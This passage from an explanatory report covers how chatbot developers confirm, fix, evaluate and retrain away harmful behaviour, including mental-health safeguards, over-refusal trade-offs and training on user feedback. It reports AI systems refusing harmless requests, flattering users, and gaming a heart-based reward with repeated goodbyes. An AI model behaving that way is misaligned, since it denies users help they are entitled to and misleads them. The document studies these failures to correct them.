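Even a real rise in reports may have a cause outside the model. News coverage can multiply reports, as it did with the antidepressant in New Zealand. The people who give feedback may also change, and for this reason *Who's in Charge?* did not attribute a rise in Claude's feedback data to any model version. Plotting the reports by day can help, since a jump on the day of a news story points to the coverage. A better precaution is to give the update to a randomly chosen half of users for two weeks and compare the reports from the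 two halves. News coverage then affects both groups, though the update could still change how willing people are to report.

With this few reports, duplicates could erase the signal, so someone has to read all 90 to check for them. If 50 were copies of one complaint, the ratio would fall to about 1.1, with an interval from 0.7 to 1.7.

A developer that checks many categories will also get false alarms. With 200 categories and no real change in any of them, about five would have an interval entirely above 1 by chance. The European Medicines Agency's *GVP Module IX Addendum I* advises using objectively defined criteria, where possible, to choose what to investigate. For a chatbot, that means setting the categories and thresholds before the update is released, so that nobody can change them afterwards to hide an unwelcome result.

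If the signal remains after these checks, the reviewers try to reproduce the reported answers on both versions. To learn how often each version encourages delusions, they then need a random audit or a replay of past conversations, with extra sampling of conversations about persecution or secret missions.

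## Fixing a confirmed failure and checking the fix

In the invented honey case, reviewers confirmed that a chatbot was recommending honey for babies' coughs about 100 times a day. The employee responsible could add a line to the system prompt the same afternoon, while retraining the model would take weeks. Doing both usually makes sense, because the prompt change limits the harm until the retrained model is ready.

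### The range of fixes

The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

| Fix | Speed | Reach | Main side effect | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an instruction to the system prompt | Hours | Products that use that prompt | The model may apply it to harmless requests | Until someone removes it or a new model responds to it differently |
| Filter answers, or route conversations to another model | Hours to days, longer for a new classifier | Conversations the classifier catches | False alarms disrupt harmless conversations | Until users' wording changes |
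| Roll back to the previous version | Hours to days | Everyone on the new version | Old faults return and improvements disappear | Until the next update |
| Change the behaviour rules | Days to weeks | Nobody, until a prompt, filter or training applies them | A badly drafted rule affects every fix based on it | Often years |
| Change the model through post-training | Weeks to months | Every product that adopts the new version | Unrelated behaviour can get worse | Until the developer replaces the model |

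Anthropic uses the system prompt on its Claude.ai site to guide how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm. A company that builds its own product on Claude writes its own prompt, so a correction to the Claude.ai prompt wouldn't reach that company's customers. Developers sometimes replace prompt instructions with training later. OpenAI gave earlier models extra instructions to stop them overwriting users' work, then trained GPT-5.6 to be careful without those instructions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the flagship version matched its predecessor on a test of completing difficult tasks without overwriting data.

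Filters and routing both rely on a classifier to pick out risky conversations. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI said these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently. Anthropic has a classifier that leaves Claude's answer alone and adds a banner with helplines, so a false alarm does little harm. A false alarm does more harm when it blocks an answer. When OpenAI tightened its safeguards against hacking for GPT-5.6, the new safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. OpenAI acknowledged that harmless users would also be affected, and let them retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

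A rollback helps only if the update caused the failure. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. But restoring an older version won't stop the honey advice if that version gave it too.

Changing the written rules has no effect by itself unless the developer has already trained the model to follow whatever rules appear in its prompt. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 this way for computer use. The system message contains a policy on when the model must ask the user before acting, and OpenAI can change that policy quickly if it finds a problem.

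Post-training gives the most thorough correction, but developers now replace models so often that a correction may not last long. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) announced on 6 August that new models would replace GPT-5.5 Instant, which had been ChatGPT's default in May. Older versions of GPT-5.6 remained in OpenAI's coding tool and its product for office work, so a correction to the new versions would not have reached every user. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists two updates to another model, GPT-6 Luna, in October 2026 alone. The example answers, rules and tests behind a correction can outlast the model if someone reuses them for the next one.

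### Refusing harmless requests

The most common side effect of a safety fix is that the model refuses harmless requests or adds so many warnings that the answer is hard to find. Suppose the chatbot in the honey case also has 20,000 conversations a day about coughs in adults and older children, for whom honey is a reasonable remedy. An instruction never to recommend honey would prevent 100 dangerous answers but make up to 20,000 others less useful. An instruction to ask for the child's age first would be much better. Even if the model misapplied it in 2% of the other conversations, 400 people would get an unnecessary question or warning, which is a small inconvenience compared with the danger to 100 babies.

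A test that contains only dangerous requests can't detect this problem, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) compared Ash, a chatbot made for mental health support, with three versions of GPT-5. They asked each model 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, and counted how often it answered directly. Ash never directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated as high-risk, while the GPT-5 models did so between 34% and 79% of the time. But on the very low-risk questions, the GPT-5 models always answered directly and Ash did so only 5% of the time.

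That caution may suit a therapy app, but it would be a fault in a general chatbot. Stamatis and colleagues nevertheless include direct answers to the low-risk questions in their figures for "enabling or harmful content", which makes Ash look better. Four of the six researchers work for the company that makes Ash.

Developers can avoid this mistake by testing harmful requests alongside harmless ones that look similar. Anthropic found that, on single messages about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of the clearly dangerous requests and refused 0.075% of the harmless ones. Its predecessor, Opus 4.1, responded appropriately to 97.2% of the dangerous requests and refused none of the harmless ones, so the improvement came with only a very small increase in refusals of harmless requests.

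OpenAI changed its training partly to avoid blunt refusals. Older models learned to decide whether a user's intent was harmful and then comply or refuse. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe completions", which reward the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules. A model trained this way can explain how a poison affects the body while leaving out how to obtain it. OpenAI reported that the method made answers safer and more helpful than those of an earlier model trained to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots safety against helpfulness on legitimate requests, and the new model improves on both.

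### OpenAI's mental-health update of October 2025

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a process with five steps:

1. **Define the problem.** OpenAI mapped the types of harm and concentrated on three areas: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot.
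2. **Measure it.** The company used tests, data from real conversations and user research to learn where the risks arose.
3. **Validate the approach.** Outside experts in mental health and safety reviewed the definitions and policies.
4. **Reduce the risk.** OpenAI retrained the model and changed the product around it.
5. **Keep measuring.** It checked whether the changes had worked and revised them where necessary.

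OpenAI also wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the features of sensitive conversations and of good and bad answers. The guide on emotional reliance, for example, separates healthy use from an exclusive attachment that damages someone's relationships or interferes with their obligations. OpenAI used the guides to train the model and to grade it. In one published example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The updated model's reply takes his fear seriously, says that no aircraft can do this, suggests ways to calm down and encourages him to contact someone.

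More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with OpenAI's update, which combined slow and fast fixes. Some wrote ideal answers for the model to learn from, while others rated answers or advised on the approach. OpenAI also made its written rules more explicit, expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and added reminders to take breaks.

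| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users with possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% (explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent) | 0.15% |
| Messages with possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired responses in production traffic | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Score on automated tests, before and after | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |
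| Fall in undesired responses on those tests | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Fall compared with GPT-4o, in clinicians' ratings | 39% | 52% | 42% |

These small percentages represent a lot of people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the shares hadn't changed since October, about 630,000 of them showed possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, and about 1.35 million showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

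The three kinds of result are not interchangeable. The traffic figures compare the updated service with the GPT-5 model of 15 August, and the figure for suicide and self-harm also reflects other safeguards that OpenAI introduced over the same period. The traffic figures are also relative, so nobody can tell how many bad answers remain without the original rates. For psychosis and emotional reliance, the automated tests show a larger fall in bad answers than the traffic figures do, probably in part because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly.

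For the clinicians' ratings, OpenAI used an older model, GPT-4o, as the comparison. Some of the improvement over GPT-4o may therefore have come with the original GPT-5 instead of the October update. The German technology site heise, in an article titled *ChatGPT*, found the reason for choosing GPT-4o unclear.

The clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Two clinicians who each rejected half the answers at random would agree 50% of the time, and two who each rejected one in five at random would agree 68% of the time, barely below the reported range. Either way, there is considerable doubt about what a good answer is. A score of 92% measures agreement with OpenAI's guides, which some clinicians would probably dispute.

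OpenAI does not mention user reports in its account. The prevalence estimates and the falls of 65% to 80% came from analysing traffic, and the falls of 39% to 52% came from experts' assessments. Experts also wrote many of the ideal answers. The "user research" in the second step may have included complaints or interviews, but OpenAI doesn't explain what it was. User reports probably couldn't have replaced most of this work, because someone who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts is unlikely to report a chatbot for agreeing with him.

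Other scores also changed after the update. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports scores for 13 kinds of forbidden content. Twelve improved, but the score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. On SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 factual questions, the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. That rise is probably too large to be chance, though OpenAI didn't show that the mental-health training caused it. A developer that tested only the behaviour it meant to fix would not have noticed these changes.

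### Risk that builds up over a conversation

A question about the maximum dose of a painkiller is ordinary on its own but alarming if the user wrote an hour earlier that they wanted to die. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an update, published on 14 May, meant to make the model detect such connections. The update covers suicide, self-harm and harm to other people.

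OpenAI trained the model to consider warning signs from earlier in a conversation when answering a later request. To carry such signs across separate conversations, it created "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. Mental-health experts advised on when to write a summary and how long it should influence later answers.

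OpenAI measured how often the model gave the intended safe answer in difficult test conversations. In long single conversations, the rate improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively. These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't publish the starting scores. A 50% improvement could mean going from 40% safe answers to 60%, which removes a third of the unsafe answers, or from 60% to 90%, which removes three quarters.

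OpenAI also checked for side effects. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because a mistaken summary could make the model needlessly cautious in a later conversation, and the user might not know why.

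Fixed test conversations can't show how a user would react to a different answer. By September 2026, OpenAI was also using simulated users that respond to whatever the model writes. In these tests, a grader checks every answer instead of only the last one, and the score is the share of safe answers. Even if 99% of answers are safe, a conversation with 50 answers has about a 39% chance of containing at least one unsafe answer (1 − 0.99^50), assuming failures are independent.

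OpenAI has also added a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's answer. Adult users can name a trusted contact, whom the company may alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026), the Japanese announcement of the feature, explains that both automated systems and trained reviewers look for signs of this risk. Human review makes sense because wrongly alerting a contact is much worse than wrongly showing the user a helpline number.

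Outside testers have been less satisfied than OpenAI with its protections for teenagers. In September 2026, the company reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in all six areas of its tests for users under 18. The next month, the child safety group Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas and called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). According to a report covered in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), the alerts to parents had not worked. A model can improve on its predecessor and still not be safe enough, and testing its answers can't show whether alerts reach parents.

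### Measuring rare failures

OpenAI's estimate for messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania was 0.01%, or one in 10,000. At that frequency, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of the real cases (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99.9% of the other messages (its specificity). In a million messages:

| | Real cases | Other messages | Total |
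|---|---|---|---|
| Detector raises an alarm | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| Detector stays silent | 10 | 998,900 | 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 alarms are right, or about 8%. A developer that counted alarms would therefore overestimate the number of cases by a factor of 11. It can correct for this if it knows how accurate the detector is:

**true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false alarm rate)**

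With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, this gives (0.00109 − 0.001) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001), or one in 10,000. But if the real false alarm rate were 0.11%, there would be about 100 extra alarms per million messages, and the formula, still using 0.1%, would give more than two cases in 10,000. An error of 0.01 percentage points would therefore double the estimate. For this reason, OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably.

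A second, more careful check can remove most of the false alarms. If it keeps 95% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, about 86 real cases and ten false alarms remain, so about nine alarms in ten are now correct. The developer still has to search for the cases that the first detector missed, because the second check runs only on the cases that the first one flagged.

Counting failures is only part of the job, because the developer also has to show that the fix worked. As with reproducing a reported output, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability *p* is below one in 10,000, that chance must be no more than 5%:

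**n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 1/10,000) ≈ 30,000**

So the developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 47,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an update has halved the failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000, the developer needs roughly 470,000 answers from each version.

The honey failure is easier to check because it occurred in 12 of 60 attempts. About 3,000 answers that don't mention honey would show that the rate is now below one in 1,000. Because wording matters so much, the team should spread the trials over many phrasings, including some where the parent mentions the baby's age early and asks about the cough much later.

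When failures are rare, an audit of real conversations also finds few cases. Stamatis and colleagues had a language model check 20,000 conversations with Ash, four times each, for signs of suicide risk or self-injury. When the model found signs that Ash's own classifier had missed, two clinical psychologists reviewed the conversation. They found three cases of self-injury in which the user had not received crisis resources, and no such cases of suicide risk. The three cases amount to 1.5 per 10,000 conversations, but with so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 4.4. The real rate could be higher, because nobody reviewed conversations in which the language model found nothing. For half the conversations, the model also had to find signs in at least three of its four checks to prompt a review.

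Comparing real traffic before and after an update can also mislead, because a drop in misbehaviour may have nothing to do with the update. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. Some of that variation may have come from changes to the system prompt, but users' habits also shift, for example when school holidays begin. Replaying the same conversations with both versions avoids this problem.

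### Turning failures into evaluation sets

Without a permanent test, a corrected failure can return unnoticed in a later model. To make a test from the honey report, the team removes the personal details and cuts the conversation just before the bad answer. It then writes a rule for grading new answers, such as "does not recommend honey for a child under one". It adds reworded versions and harmless cases, such as a seven-year-old with a cough, and keeps all of them out of the training data, because a model trained on them might memorize the answers without learning that honey is unsafe for babies.

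OpenAI's main collection of this kind, Production Benchmarks, consists of conversations representing difficult examples from real use, chosen because existing models had not answered them well. Automated graders check whether each new answer breaks OpenAI's policies. In October 2025, OpenAI added sets for emotional reliance and mental health and ran the older August model on them for comparison.

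Some test sets come directly from user feedback. To test factual accuracy, OpenAI uses ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged an error. It measures whether a new model repeats the flagged error and whether it makes any error at all. The second measure matters because a model could correct the wrong date that a user reported but invent a name in the same answer. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did substantially better on both measures, and it used the test again in its October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

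Anthropic selected conversations, shared through its feedback button, in which users had expressed suicidal thoughts or other mental health struggles. Many were with older versions of Claude that had sometimes responded badly. Anthropic then had newer models continue these conversations partway through. This tests whether a model can recover from a bad start, because it treats the earlier answers as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73%, and the older Opus 4.1 36%.

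Anthropic did the same with a broad set of older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. Haiku 4.5 corrected course in 37% of them and Opus 4.5 in only 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, which users sometimes found excessive, and had reduced this pushback in Opus. Fixing one fault can therefore make another worse, so someone has to decide how much pushback is acceptable.

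Tests built from failures overstate how often a model fails in ordinary use. Suppose a model has 9,000 easy conversations, in which it fails 1% of the time, and 1,000 hard ones, in which it fails 40% of the time. It fails in 90 + 400 = 490 conversations, or 4.9%. If the developer builds a test from those 490 conversations and runs the same model on it, the model fails about 161 of them (40% of 400 plus 1% of 90), or 33%, which is almost seven times its failure rate across all 10,000 conversations.

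In the same example, the model first failed in all 490 conversations and then in only 161, although nobody had changed it. To check a fix, the developer therefore has to compare the new version with a fresh run of the old one, as OpenAI did with its August model. Even that isn't enough if the new version fails in different conversations. Suppose it is no better overall, but a different 1,000 conversations are hard for it. Its error rate on the old model's failures would be only about 2%, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

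This may help explain why OpenAI's own tests of this kind, the "challenging prompts" in the study by Williams and colleagues, did little better than chance at predicting whether misbehaviour would rise or fall. OpenAI now publishes forecasts from replayed traffic alongside the scores on hard cases. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted that forbidden mental-health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02% of responses and that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. It judged both changes statistically significant, but it used a lenient threshold and did not correct for testing several categories, so either could be due to chance.

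Evaluation sets also become less useful over time, most simply because models improve until almost all of them pass. OpenAI introduced Production Benchmarks because its earlier tests had become too easy. One of its tests for hidden malicious instructions also became too easy. GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 on it, GPT-5.2 scored 0.971 and GPT-5.5 scored 1.000. OpenAI dropped the test in September 2026. An old test on which models score perfectly is still worth running, since a later drop would reveal that a fault had returned, but it can no longer show which of two good models is safer.

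Policies, graders and users also change, so OpenAI cautions against comparing scores from different system cards. A test can also be too narrow from the start. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) notes that most tests of AI in mental health had focused on emergencies, so developers knew less about conversations about everyday stress or a difficult relationship. More than 80 licensed experts helped build the new benchmark, which covers those conversations too.

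A developer can slow this ageing by adding newly confirmed failures every month, along with a random sample of recent conversations that nobody reported. The confirmed failures keep the test difficult, and the random sample shows how the model does on average. Old cases such as the honey question should stay in a separate set that every new version has to pass, because users will still ask later models about babies' coughs.

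## Training a model on what users say

In the honey case, developers could use the parents' feedback for training as well as testing. They can turn ratings into a reward signal, corrections into better example answers, or bad outputs into examples of what not to write.

### Ratings as a reward signal

A rating applies to one answer, but a reward model trained on many ratings can score answers that nobody has rated. Meta built such a model from "Love" reactions, the hearts that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe the process:

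1. They collected a million answers from production traffic and labelled each one 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't. Only about 0.1% of answers get a heart, so they oversampled those until they made up 10% of the data.
2. They trained a small language model to predict the label from the conversation and the answer.
3. The chatbot wrote four answers to each request, and training made the answer with the highest predicted chance of a heart more likely.
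4. On separate sets of requests, they trained the chatbot with two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both based on expert annotators' judgements.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score correlated strongly (0.95) with the change in hearts that users gave. But a 0 can mean either a dangerous answer or a good one that the user read and closed. And if a grateful parent gave a heart to the honey advice, the reward model would learn to score that advice highly.

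### Corrections as better example answers

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, built training data from complaints that users had typed during real ChatGPT conversations. Applied to the honey case, their method would work like this:

1. A language model searches conversations for signs of dissatisfaction and finds a parent who replied, "My pharmacist says no honey before age one."
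2. The model summarises what the user wanted.
3. Software cuts the conversation just before the bad answer, and a model writes a new answer with the summary in its instructions.
4. The developer trains the chatbot to prefer the new answer to the old one.

The last step commonly uses direct preference optimization, which compares the model with a frozen copy from before the training:

**margin = ln(new ÷ old probability of the preferred answer) − ln(new ÷ old probability of the rejected answer)**

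Training increases this margin, but has less effect as the margin grows. If the answer that warns against honey becomes twice as probable and the answer that recommends it half as probable, the margin is ln 2 − ln 0.5, or about 1.4.

Shi and colleagues obtained 20,281 samples. Training on them raised the score of a small model, Phi 3, from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers to general requests. Most of that gain probably came from imitating GPT-4, which wrote the preferred answers. Phi 3 reached 32.5% after similar training on GPT-4 answers without user feedback, and another model, Qwen 2, scored slightly higher without the feedback than with it.

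Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the rewritten answer. They calculate how probable the model would have found each word of its original answer if it had already seen the user's reply:

**word score = ln(probability with the user's reply ÷ probability without it)**

Suppose the model gave "honey" a probability of 20%, which drops to 1% when the pharmacist's warning is included. The score is ln(0.01 ÷ 0.20), or about −3, so training makes the word less likely in that context. After training on 14,000 real conversations, an eight-billion-parameter model improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.

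### Bad outputs as negative examples

Some reports say only that an answer was dangerous. A developer can still train on that answer with the Cringe loss, which Leonard Adolphs and colleagues introduced in 2022. For each word of the bad output, the training program picks another word from the model's own most likely choices at that point. It then penalises the model by

**loss = −ln[P(alternative) ÷ (P(alternative) + P(bad word))]**

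Suppose the bad output was "Honey is safe for a six-month-old", and the model gave "safe" a probability of 60% and "unsafe" 20%. The loss is −ln(0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6)), or about 1.4. If training changes the probabilities to 10% and 40%, the loss falls to about 0.2. But the alternative word comes from the same model that got the answer wrong, so the program could just as easily have picked "fine".

### BlenderBot 3x

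In 2023 Xu and colleagues at Meta combined a reward model with the Cringe loss to retrain BlenderBot 3. They had 94,428 user ratings and 22,928 labels from paid crowdworkers. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the two and tested them on messages whose labels three crowdworkers agreed on. They also tested how well each model could tell safe messages from unsafe ones.

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy, good or bad | Accuracy, safe or unsafe |
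|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' ratings, without those of unreliable users | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and filtered users' ratings | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Crowdworkers' labels, users' ratings and public safety data | 87.5% | 98.2% |

A reward model trained on crowdworker labels performed much better than one trained on user ratings, even though there were four times as many ratings. Part of that advantage arose because crowdworkers also judged the test messages. Adding the user ratings to the crowdworker labels made the model slightly better at recognizing good answers but worse at recognizing unsafe ones. Xu and colleagues mostly used the mixture that included publicly available safety data.

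The reward model then labelled the chatbot's messages in the collected conversations. Xu and colleagues trained the chatbot to imitate the good messages and applied the Cringe loss to the bad ones. They had the new version write fresh answers, labelled those too, and trained again. Crowdworkers judged the results on 213 conversations that the reward model had not trained on. The share of good responses rose from 85.3% to 88.7% after one round, 90.9% after two and 94.4% after three. Inappropriate responses fell from 1.3% to 0.4%.

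Experiments on a smaller version of the chatbot suggest how much users' ratings contributed. Initially, 83.3% of its answers were rated as good by the main reward model. Training directly on users' ratings raised that share only to 85.1%. When a reward model trained on those ratings labelled all the other messages too, the share reached 89.5%, close to the 90.4% achieved with the main reward model. So users' ratings were almost as useful as paid labels for general quality, once a reward model had extended them to unrated messages. The scores are probably too high, though, because the main reward model was used to rate chatbots trained partly on its own labels.

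### Safety results for BlenderBot 3x

The text before the chatbot's answer was harmless in all 213 conversations, so the 94.4% doesn't measure how it handled provocation. Xu and colleagues tested that separately on the smaller version, using conversations that contained varying amounts of text flagged by the original safety filter.

| Training | Answers the reward model approved | Safe answers, harmless conversations | Safe answers, most hostile conversations |
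|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 83.3% | 98.2% | 64.2% |
| Good and bad labels from the reward model | 90.4% | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| The same, plus unsafe outputs as negative examples | 71.3% | 98.0% | 64.8% |
| The same labels, plus one fixed safe reply | 39.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| The same labels, plus varied safe replies | 87.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Varied safe replies, discouraged in harmless conversations | 90.4% | 100% | 99.6% |

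Training on good and bad labels made the chatbot better overall but no safer, and it did worse in the most hostile conversations. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model measured many things besides safety, and that some messages labelled good were unsafe. Using unsafe outputs as negative examples often led to incoherent answers, apparently because the chatbot learned what to avoid but not what to say instead.

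The successful methods gave the model a reply to use in place of the unsafe one. In conversations where the chatbot had written something unsafe, Xu and colleagues trained it to call the subject sensitive and suggest talking about something else. When this reply was always worded the same way, the chatbot changed the subject far too often. They solved this by varying the reply to mention the topic and by applying the Cringe loss to such replies in harmless conversations. An automated classifier labelled replies as safe or unsafe, and it labelled changing the subject as safe, although that would be a poor response to someone who had just mentioned suicide.

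Xu and colleagues kept the conversations of hostile users, which contained many of the failures they wanted to correct, but limited what the chatbot learned from them. They filtered out unreliable users, as in Meta's experiments with trolls, and for the full-size model they also discarded messages labelled good if the user wrote unsafe messages in the conversation. Ignoring every rating from hostile conversations would have lost information, because crowdworkers approved 80.9% of the messages that users liked in those conversations, compared with 76.6% of those without feedback.

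Xu and colleagues also used the labelled conversations to retrain the separate safety filter. Its score at detecting unsafe messages from the public release rose from 51 to 98 out of 100, though the old filter was bound to do badly on this test because it had already let these messages through. On one older set of adversarial messages, the new filter scored 79, compared with 86 for the old one.

### The dispute over in-conversation feedback

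Far more people type a complaint into the chat than click a button, so developers could gain a lot by training on those complaints. Liu and colleagues studied them in WildChat and in LMSYS, a collection of chats from a site where people compare models. They found the complaints informative about users but too noisy to be a reliable training signal.

Praise was more worrying than complaints. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than random ones, and Liu and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which a user praises a jailbroken answer. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would train the model to give more answers like that one. Complaints looked less dangerous because refusals made up under 3% of answers and were no more common among the answers that users complained about.

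Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints improve answers by having GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each answer that a user had complained about. One was based only on the user's original request, and the other also used the old answer and the complaint. On LMSYS, a reward model preferred the replacement informed by the complaint 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, and 19% when it wasn't. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 replacements of each kind. The table gives the WildChat results, with higher scores being better.

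| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, written from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that led to complaints, written from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests that led to complaints, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

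Training on the complaints improved results on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly simple questions, but worsened them on WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. Their automatic feedback detector also added some noise. On conversations they had labelled by hand, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged wasn't feedback.

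Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that the main fault lies in the evaluation. Both a large and a small model had fixed more of the problems in real answers when they saw users' comments. But an AI judge that did not see the comments usually preferred the revisions written without them. That preference could be reasonable if both revisions had fixed the problem, so the researchers looked at just the cases where only the revision written with the comment had fixed it. The judge chose that revision in 34% of 215 cases for the large model and 54% of 274 for the small one.

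They suggest that a judge tends to miss the same errors that a model can't correct without help, and that style then influences the judge's decision. On planted errors, revisions made with feedback changed more of the content and less of the tone and formatting than revisions made without it.

These percentages depend on the automated check for repairs, which agreed only weakly with humans on real conversations (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). If the check was often wrong, some of the judge's apparent mistakes were correct choices. The check also used the same comment as the model that revised the answer, so it may have counted answers as repaired because they followed a mistaken user's comment.

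The experiment with planted errors is stronger evidence because the researchers knew what was wrong and the check agreed well with humans (kappa 0.81). In that experiment, the judge chose the only repaired answer in 54.6% of cases for the large model and 80.9% for the small one. So AI judges do overlook valuable corrections, especially those a strong model couldn't have made alone, but the 34% figure may be too high.

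Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a model, so they haven't shown that complaints improve one. Liu and colleagues did train one. An AI judge also scored their benchmarks, but its bias seems unlikely to explain all of the fall in Mistral's score from 51.7 to 31.8.

Better filtering may reconcile the two results. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers rewritten with users' feedback. An AI judge simulating the user preferred the model's answers to ChatGPT's originals 52.0% of the time, compared with 46.3% after training on answers rewritten from scratch. The training added 23.4 points on the user-based test when reward models filtered the data, but only 2.5 without filtering.

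Jin and colleagues discard any rewrite that the reward model scores below the original, but this filter has its own risk. If reward models have the same weakness as AI judges, the filter will sometimes discard a correction because the reward model fails to recognize a fact in it. The pharmacist's point about honey could be lost this way. An expert should check at least a sample of the medical corrections that the filter rejects.

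### Effects on safety

Most of these studies measured general quality, so a model could improve on all of their benchmarks and still give harmful advice, such as recommending honey for babies. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that a comment can help a model restore a missing safety detail, but they didn't measure how often models give harmful answers. Shi and colleagues instructed the models that wrote the preferred answers that "the response should be safe", and they removed some conversations with a moderation filter. They concede that this isn't foolproof, since some users prefer unfiltered answers.

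Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish well-meaning feedback from hostile feedback. It also learns quickly. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions. A persistent user might be able to push a model towards dangerous answers just as fast. The method also sometimes treats a change of subject as mild approval, so a parent who accepted the honey advice and then asked about nappies could slightly reinforce it.

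Meta measured safety when it trained a model on users' heart reactions. Han and colleagues gave the helpfulness reward a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward 0.3, then compared versions with different weights for hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, users gave 9.7% more hearts when the weight was 0.1 and 28% more when it was 0.3. In offline tests, helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16% respectively, and safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions. Users often give a heart when they say goodbye, and in the version with the higher weight, the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. That version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still chatting.

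Han and colleagues consider safety largely maintained, but found a direct conflict between hearts and safety. Users rarely give hearts to refusals, so the reward model scored refusals lower even when refusing was right. Removing unsafe examples from the reward model's training data barely helped. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports a similar pattern with simulated users, where cautions and plain refusals lowered a reward based on predicted satisfaction.

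To stop the needless goodbyes, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding the model for hearts only when its answer also scores high on helpfulness. A developer could apply the same rule to safety, so that hearts could not make up for a dangerous answer.

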